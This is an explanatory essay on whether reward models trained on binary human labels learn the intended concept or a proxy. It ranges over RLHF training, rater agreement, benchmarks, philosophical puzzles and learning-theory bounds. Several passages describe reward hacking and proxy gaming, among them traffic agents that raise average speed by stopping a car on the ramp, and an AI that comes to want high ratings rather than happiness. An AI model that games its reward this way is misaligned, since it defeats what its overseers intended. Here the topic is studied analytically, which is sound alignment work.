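# Whether Reward Models Learn the Intended Concept or a Proxy from Binary Human Labels

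## How a reward model is trained on binary labels and checked

A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns from human verdicts to score the output of another AI system. In chatbot training, the chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It suits qualities such as clarity or tact, which people can often recognize but nobody knows how to test with a simple program. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the usual reason for collecting verdicts instead of example answers written by people: judging is far easier than writing, and people can pick the better of two answers that they could not have written themselves.

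Most of the verdicts are binary labels, in which a person approves or rejects one output, or chooses which of two outputs they prefer.

### From sampled answers to a trained policy

Developers first collect prompts, such as questions users have asked a chatbot, and have a language model write several answers to each. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model that OpenAI described in 2022, raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert explains that these pairs are highly correlated because they share a prompt. OpenAI therefore averaged the loss over all the pairs from one prompt, which kept the reward model from overfitting.

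The overseer decides what developers should train the AI system to do, and the rater gives the labels. Written instructions tell the rater what the overseer wants. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, which is unusual, and they contained pages of guidance on ranking answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Lambert estimates that a typical contract for several batches of human data costs about $500,000, and notes that much of the first batches goes to waste while the buyer and vendor settle on a method.

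Developers then usually build the reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model already trained on a large body of text. This layer takes the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer at the last token (a word or piece of a word) and turns it into a single score. Training adjusts the network until its scores fit the labels. Most developers make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, although *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that further passes can help.

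In the last stage, the reward model replaces the raters and scores answers that none of them has labelled. The AI system being trained, called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to produce answers more like those that scored well. Developers also use reward models without further training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the user receives the one with the highest score.

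### The two forms of binary label and their losses

A loss is the number that training reduces. It is large when the model's prediction disagrees with the label and close to zero when they agree.

Where a rater approves or rejects a single answer, the model converts its score r into a probability of approval. It does so with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If y = 1 stands for approval and y = 0 for rejection, the loss is

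−[y log σ(r) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(r))],

which statisticians call binary cross-entropy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products produce labels of this form. So do mathematics problems with a known solution, where the label records whether the final answer is correct. Lambert describes a family of models for that case, outcome reward models, which apply the loss at every token and so give a running estimate of the chance that the solution ends correctly. The label covers the final answer alone, and a solution that arrives there through faulty steps counts as a success.

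For comparisons, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a hidden positive strength p, and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, with r free to take any value, gives the form that reward models use:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

If the rater preferred A, the loss is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). A score gap of 1.5 in favour of A gives a predicted probability of 0.82 that the rater prefers A, and a loss of 0.20. If the rater had preferred B, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.70, and training would have narrowed the gap and then reversed it.

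The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a high score means only that a response is better than the alternatives, not that it is good. Approve-or-reject labels do fix a zero point, since a score of 0 corresponds to an even chance of approval.

Comparisons are the more common form in practice, and many begin as graded preferences. Anthropic's raters compared answers from early versions of Claude on an eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no option for a tie. Developers usually reduce such grades to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. For Llama 2, Meta kept the strength of the preference in the loss as a margin that the score gap had to exceed. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit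 had shrunk. Developers can also build pairs without raters. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that demands lower-case letters, where a few lines of code can check which answer complied.

### Held-out accuracy and agreement between raters

The standard check is held-out accuracy, the share of labels the model predicts correctly on cases kept out of training but drawn from the same source. For comparisons, the model is right if it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose, and random guessing is right half the time.

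Reward models' accuracy on held-out human labels currently tends to fall between 70% and 80%. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of a reward model on the validation part of HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's collection of human preferences. Accuracy ranged from 72.8% for the simplest version to 76.7% for the best. In creative writing, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports 79% agreement with held-out labels from readers' votes on pairs of stories. Accuracy can vary more across subjects. *DualEval* (2026) compares a public and a proprietary reward model on prompts from an arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. On coding, the public model predicted the human's choice in 57.3% of cases and the proprietary one in 73.9%; on mathematics, the figures were 70.8% and 87.5%. The samples were small, with 120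 to 376 pairs per subject, and excluded ties, which are presumably the hardest pairs to predict.

An accuracy of 75% is better than it looks because people often disagree with each other about the labels. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters agree about 63% of the time on Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness data, citing Anthropic's 2022 paper. It attributes such disagreement to differences over values, how to interpret the instructions, and how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

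The rate at which raters agree limits how accurately a model can predict their labels. Suppose two randomly chosen raters agree on 63% of pairs of answers. If disagreement is equally likely on every pair, each rater sides with the majority view with a fixed probability q, and q² + (1 − q)² = 0.63, which gives q ≈ 0.75. A model that always predicted the majority view would match a single rater's label about 75% of the time, and no model given only the answers could do better. If instead the raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the maximum accuracy is 63%. On data this noisy, a model can come close to the best possible accuracy and still get a quarter or more of the labels wrong.

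The accuracy ceiling is higher when several people judge each comparison. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the label sources of the common test sets. HelpSteer3 uses the majority judgment of several raters, while the human-preference part of another benchmark, PPE, relies on one person per comparison. An accuracy of 75% would therefore mean different things on the two sets. Wang and colleagues point out that even HelpSteer3 retains substantial disagreement after careful filtering.

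### Public benchmarks

Held-out accuracy depends on each developer's own data, so researchers compare reward models on shared test sets. RewardBench, the first and still the most widely used, pairs good answers with bad ones in four areas: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench also varies the style of the answers, which lowers the scores of models that rate a polished but incorrect answer above a correct one.

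RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues assembled 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users, and gave most prompts one good answer and three bad ones. The model has to score the good answer highest, so random guessing succeeds only 25% of the time on these prompts. Five parts of the benchmark cover factual accuracy, precise instructions ("Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a model loses marks for strongly preferring one correct answer over another. Malik and colleagues checked the answers mainly with code, majority votes, language-model judges and manual inspection rather than raters' preferences, so the benchmark measures correctness more than taste.

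Malik and colleagues ranked more than 100 models, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came first with an average of 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on keeping to the topic but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5%.

The next table shows three reward models' results across the benchmarks. The RewardBench and RM-Bench figures come from Chen and colleagues, whose own model, STEP-GRM, had the highest average over those two tests in their comparison. The RewardBench 2 figures come from Malik and colleagues for the Skywork model and from Wang and colleagues for InternLM2.

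| Accuracy in % | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 67.1 | 53.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 67.3 | 75.8 |
| STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B (2026) | 87.2 | 75.7 | – |

InternLM2 and the Skywork model tie on RM-Bench but differ by 22 points on RewardBench 2. STEP-GRM scores lower than the Skywork model on RewardBench but clearly higher on RM-Bench. A single score is therefore a poor summary of a reward model. Newer benchmarks have moved towards particular uses. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers legal answers and presents each pair to judging models in both orders, because these models can favour an answer for its position. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports, and *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well 24 model configurations generalize across differing preferences.

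A reward model's high benchmark rank does not guarantee a good policy, and Lambert calls benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark scores correlate well with results in best-of-N sampling, but that performance in reinforcement learning could fall sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

### Reward models beside automatic checks and AI judges

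As of 2026, reward models supply only part of the training signal. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the three usual sources: trained reward models, rules that compare a final answer with a known solution, and general language models given instructions on how to judge. Rules are strict and take little compute, but they work poorly when many different answers are correct, as with a mathematical proof.

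Laboratories use different graders for different kinds of task. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. A language model grades research reports against a list of criteria. Tasks with no checkable answer go to a reward model, which compares the policy's response with a fixed reference response and converts its confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate.

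StepFun's model is a generative reward model, a newer type in which a language model writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained one on HelpSteer3, votes from a public chatbot arena and synthetic safety data, and tracked its progress on the benchmarks RM-Bench and JudgeBench and on internal validation data. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), such a model evaluates the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) still includes newly collected preference data, and averages the scores on separate criteria instead of using one overall score.

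DeepSeek has moved furthest from the classic design. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company stopped using scalar reward models, which output only a number, and now uses the policy itself as a generative reward model guided by written criteria. The paper reports that a small, varied set of human annotations is enough.

Reward models that write assessments still depend on binary labels. StepFun trains its generative reward model on preference pairs with the same log-sigmoid loss as a scalar reward model. Chen and colleagues describe the common alternative, which gives a reward of 1 if the model's final verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. In both cases, the label records which answer was preferred but not why.

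StepFun and NVIDIA also build corrections for length into the reward, because responses otherwise get longer during training. Longer answers cost more to produce, which alone justifies a correction, but the growth also raises doubt about what the reward model is scoring. A reward model that predicts held-out labels about as well as the raters' disagreement allows, and ranks high on public benchmarks, may have learned the intended concept, which is the property the overseer wants the labels to track. It may equally have learned a proxy, which is a different property that agrees with the intended concept on most or all of the training cases. Can the overseer tell from binary labels which one the model has learned?

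## What it means to have learned the intended concept

Whether a reward model has learned the intended concept depends on what counts as learning it. A model that reproduces every verdict in its training data has learned something about those verdicts. But an overseer who intends to train a policy on the model's scores also needs those scores to be accurate on answers that nobody has labelled, because the policy will write such answers.

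### Three standards

The weakest standard, *training agreement*, requires the model to give the verdict the overseer would give on the cases in its training data. *Reflective agreement* requires the model to match the verdict the overseer would reach with time to check facts, hear objections and correct slips, on every case the overseer could judge this way. The strongest standard, *internal dependence*, also requires the model's score to depend on the intended property as the model represents it, so that changing this property alone would change the score and changing an irrelevant one would not.

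All three standards concern the overseer's verdicts rather than the raters' labels, because the labels contain mistakes and a model that matched every label would have memorized a lot of noise. Real reward models meet each standard only to some degree.

Suppose an overseer wants a reward model to favour correct solutions to mathematics problems. In every training pair, the correct solution is longer because it includes steps that the wrong one skips. A model that scores only length has perfect training agreement, but it fails reflective agreement when comparing a short correct proof with a long faulty one, which the overseer could easily judge.

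Suppose a model scores each solution by whether a panel of mathematicians would accept it after a month of checking, and the panel is always right about solutions short enough to check. The model has reflective agreement, because the overseer can judge only solutions that the panel can judge, but it lacks internal dependence, because its score depends on acceptance rather than correctness. If a 10,000-page proof contained an error that no panel would find, the score would not change. Comparing the model's verdicts with the overseer's would not reveal this fault, because the overseer has no verdict on such a proof.

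In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), a written dialogue about training AI systems on human ratings, Eli Tyre asks whether the problem would disappear if the raters were omniscient. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, answers that it mostly would, but that if happy humans and ratings indicating happy humans coincided perfectly in training, the ratings could not determine which of the two the AI ended up wanting. Its behaviour after training could depend on which one it wanted.

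The dialogue also considers how exact the agreement has to be. Wentworth holds that a reward model can be slightly wrong as long as it is approximately right everywhere, though it can be less accurate about outcomes that are very bad by both its own estimate and the true one. He says that Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimize for it, is about generalization, not approximation. Tyre offers a counterexample. At 20 he tried to maximize the number of pages he read per day, and drifted towards lighter, faster books. He would not describe light books as an edge case to which the metric failed to generalize.

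The example fits Wentworth's rule better than it first appears. Page count was a tolerable measure for the books Tyre was reading when he chose it, but choosing it changed which books he read. So "everywhere" must include whatever the optimizer can reach. For a reward model, that means every answer the policy could learn to write, which is a much larger set than the answers in the training data.

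### Representing a concept and using it in the score

A reward model can represent the concept of helpfulness internally without that concept driving its output. People often miss this distinction when they argue that a large language model obviously understands what helpfulness is, and that a reward model built on it will therefore reward helpfulness.

Wentworth considers an AI system with goals that is given a trillion examples of situations people would call happy. He asks separately whether some of the system's internal processing would be organized around a human-like concept of happiness, and whether a planning process inside the system would use that concept as its target. He guesses that the system would form the concept but not plan toward it, because training rewards high ratings wherever ratings and happiness differ. He thinks training on unlabelled data would be enough to produce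 the concept.

Tyre at first takes this for the distinction between outer alignment (choosing the right feedback signal) and inner alignment (getting the AI to pursue what the signal was meant to reward). Wentworth replies that he is comparing two things that are both inside the AI.

A classic reward model has no planning process. It computes a number in one pass, so the corresponding question is whether its representation of the concept contributes to that number. The linear layer that produces the score makes the difference easy to see. Write the network's representation of an answer as a list of numbers h, and the score as

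r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …,

where the weights w come from training. Suppose h₁ records whether the answer is correct and h₂ records its length. If w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, anyone who inspected h could read off which answers were correct, yet a correct and an incorrect answer of equal length would receive the same score. Real networks rarely store one property per number, and training also alters the layers underneath, but neither complication rules out this outcome.

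When a generative reward model's written assessment discusses factual accuracy, that is evidence that the model represents accuracy, but its verdict may still depend on something else.

If the network already represents correctness, the labels only have to connect that representation to the score; otherwise, they also have to produce the concept. Wentworth notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI prompted the dialogue, would probably answer no to both of Wentworth's questions, which would make the problem harder.

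### Kinds of proxy

A reward model that falls short of reflective agreement is responding to a proxy, and proxies differ in why they match the labels.

An accidental correlate is a feature that happens to accompany the intended concept in the training data, such as length in the mathematics example. Correct solutions need not be long, and problems with short proofs would weaken or reverse the correlation. An overseer who suspected that the reward model had learned to reward length could therefore test for this by collecting pairs in which the shorter solution is correct.

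One kind of proxy is the rater's judgement, meaning whatever the rater would approve. If raters have two minutes to assess an answer about medieval history and approve a well-formatted citation without looking it up, a model that rewards plausible citations will predict their labels better than one that rewards genuine citations. This proxy matches the labels because the raters' approval produced them, and a further 100,000 labels from the same raters under the same conditions would contain the same error. The two kinds of proxy can overlap. If raters come to like long answers for their own sake, length becomes part of their judgement.

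A model can also respond to the right considerations with the wrong weights. Suppose the overseer values accuracy (a) twice as much as clarity (c), so that the intended score is 2a + c, but the model has learned a + 2c. The two formulas agree whenever one answer is both more accurate and clearer. They can disagree when one answer is more accurate and the other is clearer. An answer with a = 4 and c = 1 has an intended score of 9, and an answer with a = 1 and c = 5 has an intended score of 7. The model scores them 6 and 11, so it prefers the clearer but less accurate one. If few training pairs involve such a trade-off, the labels will barely constrain the weights.

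Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, classify proxies differently. They wrote nine faulty reward functions by hand for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each faulty reward and measured the true reward. The table lists their three classes, a traffic example of each, and the number of cases in which they recorded a fall in the true reward.

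| Class | Traffic example | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Too small a penalty for acceleration, and so for emissions | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong ontology | Average speed in place of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured on highways only | 1 | 1 |

Using average speed as a substitute for commute time shows how a reasonable substitute can fail. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The average speed rose because the more numerous cars on the highway kept moving, but the average commute got longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

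Nine functions are too few to rank the classes by danger. The misweighted Atari reward, listed as harmless in the table, reduced the true reward when Pan and colleagues trained the agent for longer.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" classifies faulty proxy rewards as misweighting, wrong ontology or wrong scope. Misweighting is the same fault as right considerations with wrong weights. Wrong ontology, in which the proxy and the true reward use different quantities to capture one concept, would cover most accidental correlates. The rater's judgement has no clear place in the scheme, because the researchers wrote the rewards themselves instead of learning them from ratings. Wrong scope describes how a learned proxy can arise more than what it is. If raters see an AI agent's final report but not the actions behind it, their labels have restricted scope, and a model trained on them may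 learn wrong weights, an accidental correlate or the rater's judgement.

### Whether there is one intended concept: grue and quus

All of this assumes that the overseer has one definite concept in mind and that the labels at least point towards it. Two well-known philosophical puzzles cast doubt on this assumption.

Nelson Goodman published the grue puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before some future date t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. A grue object doesn't have to change colour at t, because the definition depends on when it is first examined. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence for "all emeralds are green" is thus equally evidence for "all emeralds are grue", even though the second hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

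Suppose that no answer in a reward model's training data exceeds 2,000 words. The rule "approve correct answers" then fits the same labels as the rule "approve correct answers up to 2,000 words long and confident answers longer than that".

"Grue" seems artificial because its definition includes a date, but Goodman showed that "green" can be defined the same way. He defined *bleen* as blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define green as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) considers three possible faults in "grue": its reference to time and place, the way it is defined, and the unnaturalness of the property. Goodman himself favored "green" because it has a long record of use in successful predictions and "grue" has none. Defenders of naturalness hold instead that green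 things really resemble one another in a way that grue things do not.

Naturalness is a good reason to set aside the rule with the break at 2,000 words, but it helps less with the proxies that worry developers. Length is a natural property, and whatever tends to impress people is also natural for a model trained on human writing.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a further doubt, this time about the person who sets the standard. Kripke considers someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defines a function, *quus*, that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that they had always meant quus by "plus", so the answer faithful to their past use is 5. Every sum they have done fits both functions. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's remark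 that "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

Goodman's puzzle concerns which hypothesis the evidence supports or, for a reward model, which rule the labels support. Kripke's sceptic goes further and grants a person perfect memory and complete access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic claims that if even this person cannot find the fact that makes "plus" mean addition, no such fact exists. For reward models, this raises the question of whether the overseer had a definite rule to convey.

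Kripke considers and rejects several replies to the sceptic. One is that addition is the simpler hypothesis, but simplicity only helps to choose between hypotheses about what someone meant, and the sceptic denies that there is any fact about what they meant. A more popular reply is that the person means addition because they are disposed to give the sum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three objections to this reply, and each also applies to an overseer.

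The view that dispositions determine what someone means faces three objections. First, dispositions are finite. Nobody is disposed to answer a sum too long to read, just as no overseer is disposed to judge a proof of 10,000 pages. Second, people make systematic errors. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong sums, but if dispositions determined meaning, that person would be correctly computing some other function. Third, knowing what someone is disposed to say doesn't establish what they ought to say under the rule.

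Reflective agreement is a dispositional standard because it defines the overseer's concept by what they would say after reflection. Reflection would correct some errors, such as forgetting to carry a digit in addition. But the standard still fails when a mistake survives reflection, and it doesn't cover cases the overseer could not judge even after reflecting.

Kripke proposes, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that people are entitled to say that someone means addition if that person's answers agree often enough with the community's. Developers do something similar when they take the majority verdict of several raters. But the sceptic can ask the same question about the community, since it too has computed only finitely many sums. With labels, all the raters may also share an error, which the majority verdict would then contain.

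Philosophers have not settled the matter, and Verheggen treats the central issues as still open in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. An overseer can nevertheless set most of the sceptic's argument aside. Kripke calls the quus hypothesis "absolutely wild", and if the argument succeeded it would apply to every word, including "length" and "proxy", so it gives no particular reason to distrust a reward model. Goodman's puzzle is harder to dismiss, because a finite set of labels fits many rules, some of which a network could plausibly learn.

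### Whether a vague concept is easier to learn

Words like "happy" and "helpful" raise a more ordinary problem than quus does. People who agree on the clear cases still disagree about others, and may not know what they think about those.

Wentworth uses happiness as his example. He recalls from a textbook on the psychology of well-being that different measures of happiness do not correlate very well. How happy people say they are during an activity does not match how happy they expected to be or how happy they later remember being. He says he might spend 95% of a day at a theme park in queues, but the queues make up about 30% of what he remembers. Whether the day was happy depends on which measure of happiness one means.

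Tyre thinks vagueness might make the problem easier. He has no precise concept of happiness for an AI to match, only a "fuzzy cloud", and many of the concepts an AI might form would fit it well enough. He imagines giving the AI a trillion labelled situations, including picnics, films with friends, hard work on a project, and near misses such as going camping and hating it. He describes the aim as bounding a volume rather than hitting a point, and enough examples could bound it on every dimension that matters. The examples would leave some details of the concept open, but these might be harmless. He would not mind if the AI came to prefer that happy people exist as computer emulations, but he would be horrified if it filled the world with figures that acted as if they were having fun and felt nothing.

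Wentworth answers that a concept can be fuzzy in two ways. It can be a single cluster with no sharp edge but a definite centre and spread, in which case people know what they are talking about and the fuzziness does no harm. Or there can be several separate clusters, with nothing to settle which one the word refers to. In his example of the second kind, Alice asks for a "flurgle", which might be a chair, a petunia, a volcano or a blue whale, and Bob brings her a petunia. Alice's uncertainty about what she wants does not mean that any of the four will satisfy her, so Bob may well have brought the wrong thing.

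Tyre accepts the verdict on Alice but doubts that it applies to happiness. He suspects that happiness is an intermediate case, with several tight clusters that together form a looser one, so there is something to learn. He also points out that Bob had only one undefined word to go on, while training supplies vastly more information, as if Alice and Bob had played a million rounds of twenty questions. Wentworth does not pursue the point. He says things might turn out all right if someone managed to align an AI with the concept, but he regards getting the AI to aim at it as the harder problem.

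Twenty questions is a useful comparison because the game works only if the person answering has an object in mind. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of candidates, so two questions would be enough to separate Alice's four, if she could answer them. Tyre's argument is strongest when people can reject wrong candidates but can't define the right one. Alice may have no definition of a flurgle and still know, when she sees the whale, that she did not want it.

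If the overseer has no settled view of a concept, collecting more labels will not produce one. Suppose 60% of raters take "helpful" to mean doing what the user asked, and 40% take it to mean giving the user what they need. On pairs where the two readings conflict, a Bradley–Terry model minimizes its loss by predicting a 60% preference for the answer that does what the user asked, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41. That gap reflects how common each reading is among the raters and matches neither group's view of how much better one answer is than the other.

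Labels also cannot set the limits of a concept along a dimension that never varies in the examples. In Tyre's trillion situations, every happy person is both conscious and made of flesh and blood. Tyre regards consciousness as essential and flesh and blood as optional, but the labels give no basis for telling the two apart, so a model could treat consciousness as optional instead.

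## What right-or-wrong feedback can establish when the hypotheses are fixed

A label can only eliminate hypotheses. If the overseer approves a short answer, that eliminates every rule that would reject it, but doesn't show which of the remaining rules is the intended one. What a set of labels can establish therefore depends on the hypothesis space, H, which is the set of all rules the learner could have ended up with. Much of learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, assumes that H is fixed and contains the intended concept, and that labels are always correct. Under these assumptions, computer scientists have proved that a learner often needs surprisingly few labels.

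### Learning by elimination

The simplest learner starts with a list of every hypothesis in H and deletes each one that a label contradicts. The hypotheses that remain are called the version space. The method also works for comparisons, where each case is a pair of answers and each hypothesis ranks one above the other.

Suppose answers differ only in whether they are correct, confident and long. That gives eight kinds of answer. A concept classifies each kind as good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. They include "correct", "long" and "correct but short", along with oddities such as "has exactly two of the three features".

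Now suppose the training data contain only correct, confident, long answers, all labelled good, and wrong, hesitant, short answers, all labelled bad. However many labels there are, they determine the verdict on two of the eight kinds of answer and leave six open, so 2⁶ = 64 concepts still fit the data. Of these, 32 classify a correct, hesitant, short answer as good and 32 classify it as bad. The same even split occurs on each of the other five unseen kinds. If H contains all 256 concepts, the only way to learn the verdict on a kind of answer is to get a label for it.

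A smaller H lets each label do more. Suppose H contains just the three single-feature rules: "correct", "confident" and "long". All three survive the training data, because each approves the answers labelled good and rejects those labelled bad. Two further questions are enough to separate them:

| Answer shown to the overseer | Verdict under "correct" | Verdict under "confident" | Verdict under "long" |
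|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, hesitant, long | good | bad | good |
| Correct, confident, short | good | good | bad |

If the overseer approves both answers, only "correct" remains. Each of the other two rules also has its own pattern of verdicts, so the two questions identify whichever of the three rules is right. If the overseer rejects both answers, the learner knows that no rule in H is right. A single question about a correct, hesitant, short answer would be enough if the overseer approved it, because approval would rule out both "confident" and "long", but rejection would leave those two rules tied.

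If H had contained all 256 concepts, the same two labels would have left 16, still evenly split on each of the four remaining kinds of answer. The labels were equally informative in both cases. The difference came from the decision to leave out the 61 other concepts that fitted the training data just as well.

### Random examples

Real hypothesis spaces are far too large to list, so it matters how quickly the number of labels has to grow with the size of H. The best-known result concerns a learner that receives randomly drawn cases with their labels and returns any hypothesis that fits them all. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, notes from a Princeton course on learning theory, show that it is enough to have

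m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

labels. Here |H| is the number of hypotheses, ε is the error rate the overseer will tolerate, and δ is the acceptable risk that the learner returns a hypothesis with a higher error rate than that.

The proof starts with a hypothesis whose error rate is above ε. Such a hypothesis agrees with one random label with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent labels with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m labels is below |H|e^(−εm). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

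With about a million hypotheses (2²⁰) and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 1,850 labels. Because the formula uses only the logarithm of |H|, doubling the number of hypotheses adds just 69 labels, while halving the tolerated error rate doubles the total.

The theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence, that every hypothesis that fits all 1,850 labels is right on at least 99% of cases from the same source as the training data. Many hypotheses may fit, so the learner may not have found the intended concept. If the source produces only the two kinds of answer in the three-feature example, "long" has an error rate of zero, and a learner that returns it meets the standard, even though the guarantee doesn't cover short correct answers.

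The formula also has little direct use for modern reward models. A network with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has up to 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings. If each setting counts as a hypothesis, the formula gives about 9 trillion labels. Reward models predict held-out labels reasonably well after training on far fewer. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a number of labels that is always enough, though a particular learner may need fewer. But counting hypotheses therefore cannot explain why these networks generalize.

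### Online learning

A policy's answers change during training, so random sampling from a fixed source poorly describes how developers use a reward model. Online learning does not assume such sampling. The learner receives one case at a time, predicts its label, and then receives feedback on whether the prediction was right. The cases can arrive in any order, including one chosen by an adversary who knows how the learner works. The goal is to make few mistakes in total.

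If the learner predicts with any hypothesis that has survived so far, each mistake eliminates at least that hypothesis (Sutherland and Hu, 2025, *Online Learning*, lecture notes, University of British Columbia). The learner can therefore make up to |H| − 1 mistakes, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. With 2²⁰ hypotheses, that is 1,048,575 mistakes.

The halving algorithm does much better by predicting whatever most of the surviving hypotheses predict. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the survivors were wrong too, and the learner deletes them. The correct hypothesis is never deleted, so at least one always remains. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) uses this argument to prove that the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, or 20 with 2²⁰ hypotheses. With the three single-feature rules the limit is one mistake, and with all 256 concepts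 it is eight, one for each kind of answer.

The mistakes can come at any time. As Littlestone notes, an adversary could repeat the same case any number of times before moving to cases the learner cannot yet handle. A reward model could judge a million long, correct answers without an error and then fail on the first short one. Twenty mistakes in a million cases is an excellent record if all the mistakes are about equally serious, but not if one of them leads a developer to release a dangerous system.

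When H is infinite, there may be no limit on the number of mistakes. Sutherland and Hu consider rules that approve every case at or above some cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1. The adversary presents the midpoint between the highest case labelled bad and the lowest case labelled good, waits for the prediction, and declares it wrong. Some cut-off always fits the labels so far, so the adversary can repeat this indefinitely, and the learner errs every time.

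### Chosen questions

In active learning, the learner chooses which cases the overseer labels, so it does not have to wait until it makes a mistake to learn something. If each question splits the remaining hypotheses evenly, twenty questions reduce 2²⁰ hypotheses to one, and no strategy can guarantee this with fewer. The learner finds the exact rule without making any mistakes along the way.

Cut-off rules are the ideal case. Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* describes a pool of m unlabelled cases arranged along a line. The correct labels are "bad" up to some point and "good" after it, and the learner has to find that point. It asks about the middle case, then about the middle of whichever half still contains the change, and so on. After about log₂ m labels, it can infer the rest. If a million answers were ranked by quality, judging only about 20 of them would reveal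 the overseer's cut-off for approval.

Here the learner picks the cases, whereas in online learning an adversary picked them and could force endless mistakes with the same cut-off rules.

### When H contains an exception for every case

Sometimes no question comes close to splitting the hypotheses evenly. Let h be the intended rule, and suppose that for every case x, H also contains a rule that agrees with h everywhere except on x. The answer to a question about x rules out only the rule that differs from h on x, because all the others give the same verdict as h. The learner therefore has to ask about every case to establish that h is right.

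Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proves a result of this kind for rules that each approve exactly one string of n binary digits. She imagines an adversary who answers "no" to every question about a string as long as at least two strings remain possible. Each answer removes only one of the 2ⁿ strings, so the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions. For n = 20, that is 1,048,575 questions, compared with 20 for an H of the same size that questions can split evenly. The proof also applies to exceptions to any known rule, because we can relabel the cases so that "good" means "an exception to the rule".

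Excluding such contrived rules from H may not avoid the problem, because ordinary rules can behave in the same way. Dasgupta places m points around a circle and considers rules that approve everything on one side of a straight line. A line that misses the circle can reject every point, and a line that cuts off a sliver of the circle can approve a single point and reject the rest. The learner needs all m labels to tell these rules apart. The last layer of a reward model draws the same kind of boundary, usually in thousands of dimensions instead of two. If H contains every computer program, it must include rules with exceptions, because adding a line of code to any program can reverse its verdict on one case.

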